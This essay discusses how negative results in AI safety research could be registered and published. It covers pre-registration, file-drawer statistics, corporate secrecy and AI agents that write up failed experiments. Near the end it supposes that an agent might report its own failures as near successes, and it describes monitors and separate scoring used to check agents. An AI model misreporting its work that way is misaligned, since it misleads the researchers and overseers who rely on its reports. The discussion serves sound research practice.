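A registry would cover the failures that a selective journal rejects. In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher proposed combining a venue that deliberately accepts negative and neutral results with a system in which researchers submit their plans before they start. Ideally, the venue would promise to publish the outcome whatever it was. Researchers could then see what others had already tried, and people who forecast how AI systems behave would have a fuller set of results to work from.

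Scher then lists so many problems with the registry that the post amounts to a case against it. Somebody competent would have to check the entries, and the people best able to do that may have better uses for their time. Private work would not be included. The registry needs wide support to be useful, but a researcher gains little by joining early. Writing up a failure for a venue that colleagues don't respect may not be worth the effort, for the researcher or for the field.

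Dangerous research is another problem for the registry, because including it will bring it to more people's attention, while leaving it out may create a gap that shows a novice where to look. Registering in advance makes this worse. Researchers who discover something hazardous should be free to keep it quiet, but if they go silent after registering a plan, others could infer that they found something. Scher notes that the argument about gaps is too broad, because it would also count against any clear overview of the field, including a good literature review.

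Scher was also unsure how a registry would affect which ideas people chose to try. It might keep them from all trying the same bad idea first, or it might lead them to crowd around whatever others had registered. Scher concluded that the idea didn't seem very good, given the resources it would take and its chance of success, and suggested two measures that would take fewer resources: respected researchers could publicly encourage others to publish negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up.

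In a 2016 post on the research methods blog Data Colada, *The file-drawer problem is unfixable, and that's OK*, Simonsohn doubts that unpublished failures are worth worrying about. If an effect isn't real and researchers use the usual 5% threshold, about one study in 20 will succeed by chance. A psychologist who wanted four such successes for a paper would need to hide 76 failures, and would probably lose faith in the idea long before that. It is much easier to run one study and try different analyses until one works. Simonsohn and colleagues had shown that a little of this "p-hacking" can raise the chance of a false positive above 60%.

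The argument is sound for one researcher who runs slow, expensive studies. It fails when 20 teams each test the same bad idea once. On average, one of them gets a publishable result, and none of the other 19 has to hide more than a single failure. It also fails when studies are quick and cheap. A machine learning researcher may be able to test 20 variants of a method in an afternoon, and the chance that at least one passes a 5% threshold by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, if the tests are independent. Simonsohn is also concerned with false claims in print, but a newcomer can lose three months to a dead end even if every published paper is correct.

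Simonsohn's practical argument against registries is stronger. To use one, a reader has to find all the related studies, decide which were competent and relevant, and combine their results, which are often missing. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of medical trials, about 90% of studies had posted no results a year after they finished, and many researchers didn't post results even when the rules required it. A voluntary registry of alignment experiments would have less power to make researchers post theirs.

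The economists' randomised trial shows what it takes to get missing results out of a register. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues took 317 trials that economists had registered between 2015 and 2017, containing 5,048 hypotheses. Eight or nine years later, the average trial had reported results for only 42% of its hypotheses. The team then divided the trials at random into four groups. The authors in one group received nothing, and the others received increasing amounts of help:

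| What the authors received | Change in the share of results available |
|---|---|
| An encouraging email and a blank form for results | +0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |
| The same email, with a form listing each hypothesis and any result the team had found | +6.9 points |
| The email and completed form, plus an offer of 30 hours of research help or $1,500 | +5.5 points |

The offer of extra help made no detectable difference. Six trials used the research assistants, and nobody followed up on the offer of money. Showing that someone had read the study closely and wanted to know what was missing seems to have worked.

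Averaged over the two groups that received completed forms, availability rose by 6.2 points, but only 2.5 points came from results that had not been available anywhere. In most of the other cases, authors pointed the team to results that were already available but hard to find. Many replies explained why a result was missing but did not supply it. About half of the hypotheses explained this way had no data behind them, because the planned intervention had failed or never happened, or because nobody had collected the data. This supports the suspicion that many unpublished alignment projects have no findings to report.

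These results are discouraging for both of Scher's cheap measures, although they don't test either directly. A respected colleague may be more persuasive than an email from strangers. A grant might also work better in the month after a project fails, when the researcher still has the code and remembers what went wrong, than eight years later. The trial suggests a different measure that alignment funders could copy at little cost, which is to send each grant recipient a page listing what the proposal promised and what has appeared since, with blanks for the rest. Sempere's review of grants did something close to the first half of this.

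### What companies can keep private

Outside venues depend on researchers who are free to publish. A company can withhold a negative result, or announce it but withhold the model, the training data or the scale of the experiment. Wen and colleagues' unsuccessful trial of an AI-designed method used Anthropic's own training system, so nobody outside the company could have run it. Anthropic chose to report that failure, but readers cannot estimate how many others it or its competitors withheld.

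Companies have reasons for secrecy that prestige and grants don't address. In Akcigit and Liu's model, a firm hides a dead end so that its rival will keep wasting time on it. A report on a failed safety method may also reveal how a company trains its models, or describe a weakness that its products still have. Franco and colleagues suggest that funders could penalise researchers who don't write up their results, but a company that pays for its own research has no outside funder to penalise it. A government could require disclosure, though experience with medical registers suggests that it would also have to enforce the rule.

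Journals can unintentionally make partial disclosure slightly less attractive. The Alignment Journal regards a result as much less valuable if others can't easily reproduce it, and it wants reviewer abstracts to warn readers about missing code or data. This is a sensible precaution against companies announcing successes nobody can check. But a short statement that a popular method failed on a large private model could still help people decide what to try next. The informal notes that Anthropic and DeepMind publish are a better place for such statements, if the companies choose to include them.

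### Failures written up by AI agents

Writing up a failure takes time that a researcher could spend on the next project, but AI agents have made this work much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At those rates, 16 hours of work on a report would cost $64 instead of $2,400, not including the cost of checking it.

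Their agents also followed a routine much like the one Scher wanted for people. Before each training run, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, the reasons for trying it, the data and at least five related works. The system froze this text before results existed, so the agent could not invent a new rationale afterwards. A monitor rejected the paper if it didn't match the code. After the run, the result, whether or not the method had worked, went to a forum that all agents working on the same problem could read. No agent could skip these steps, because the evaluator did not score methods the monitors had not approved.

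A search for one kind of misbehaviour produced roughly 150 scored methods. A paper that described only the best-scoring method would make it look better than it was, because the highest of 150 noisy scores is partly luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Readers can allow for that if they have the full list. But the agent wrote each frozen paper before the run, so it can explain why a method might work but not why it failed. Karl and colleagues consider an explanation of the failure one of the most important parts of a negative result.

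An agent might also describe its own results too favourably. If it reported a failure as a near success, readers could think the problem was almost solved, which would be worse than having no report. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by having a separate program do the scoring, and anyone who publishes agents' reports of failures will need a similar check.

AI agents weaken two of Scher's objections to a registry, because they can draft the entries and read thousands of them. Scher foresaw the second use when proposing the registry. But agents also make the quality problem worse, because they can produce weak reports much faster than experts can review them.

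Machine learning conferences are already short of qualified reviewers. Submissions to NeurIPS grew about tenfold in less than a decade, to more than 27,000 in 2025, and Schaeffer and colleagues write that the number of qualified reviewers has grown far more slowly.

AI may make checking cheaper too. The Alignment Journal plans to let reviewers use language models, and is considering also giving them a report from a specialised AI reviewing service. One such service charges $30 to $50 a paper and takes about half an hour. At that price, a registry could probably afford to screen every failed experiment it received. The service would still have to determine whether an experiment failed because the idea was bad or because it was poorly carried out, which is likely to be harder than finding errors in a finished paper.
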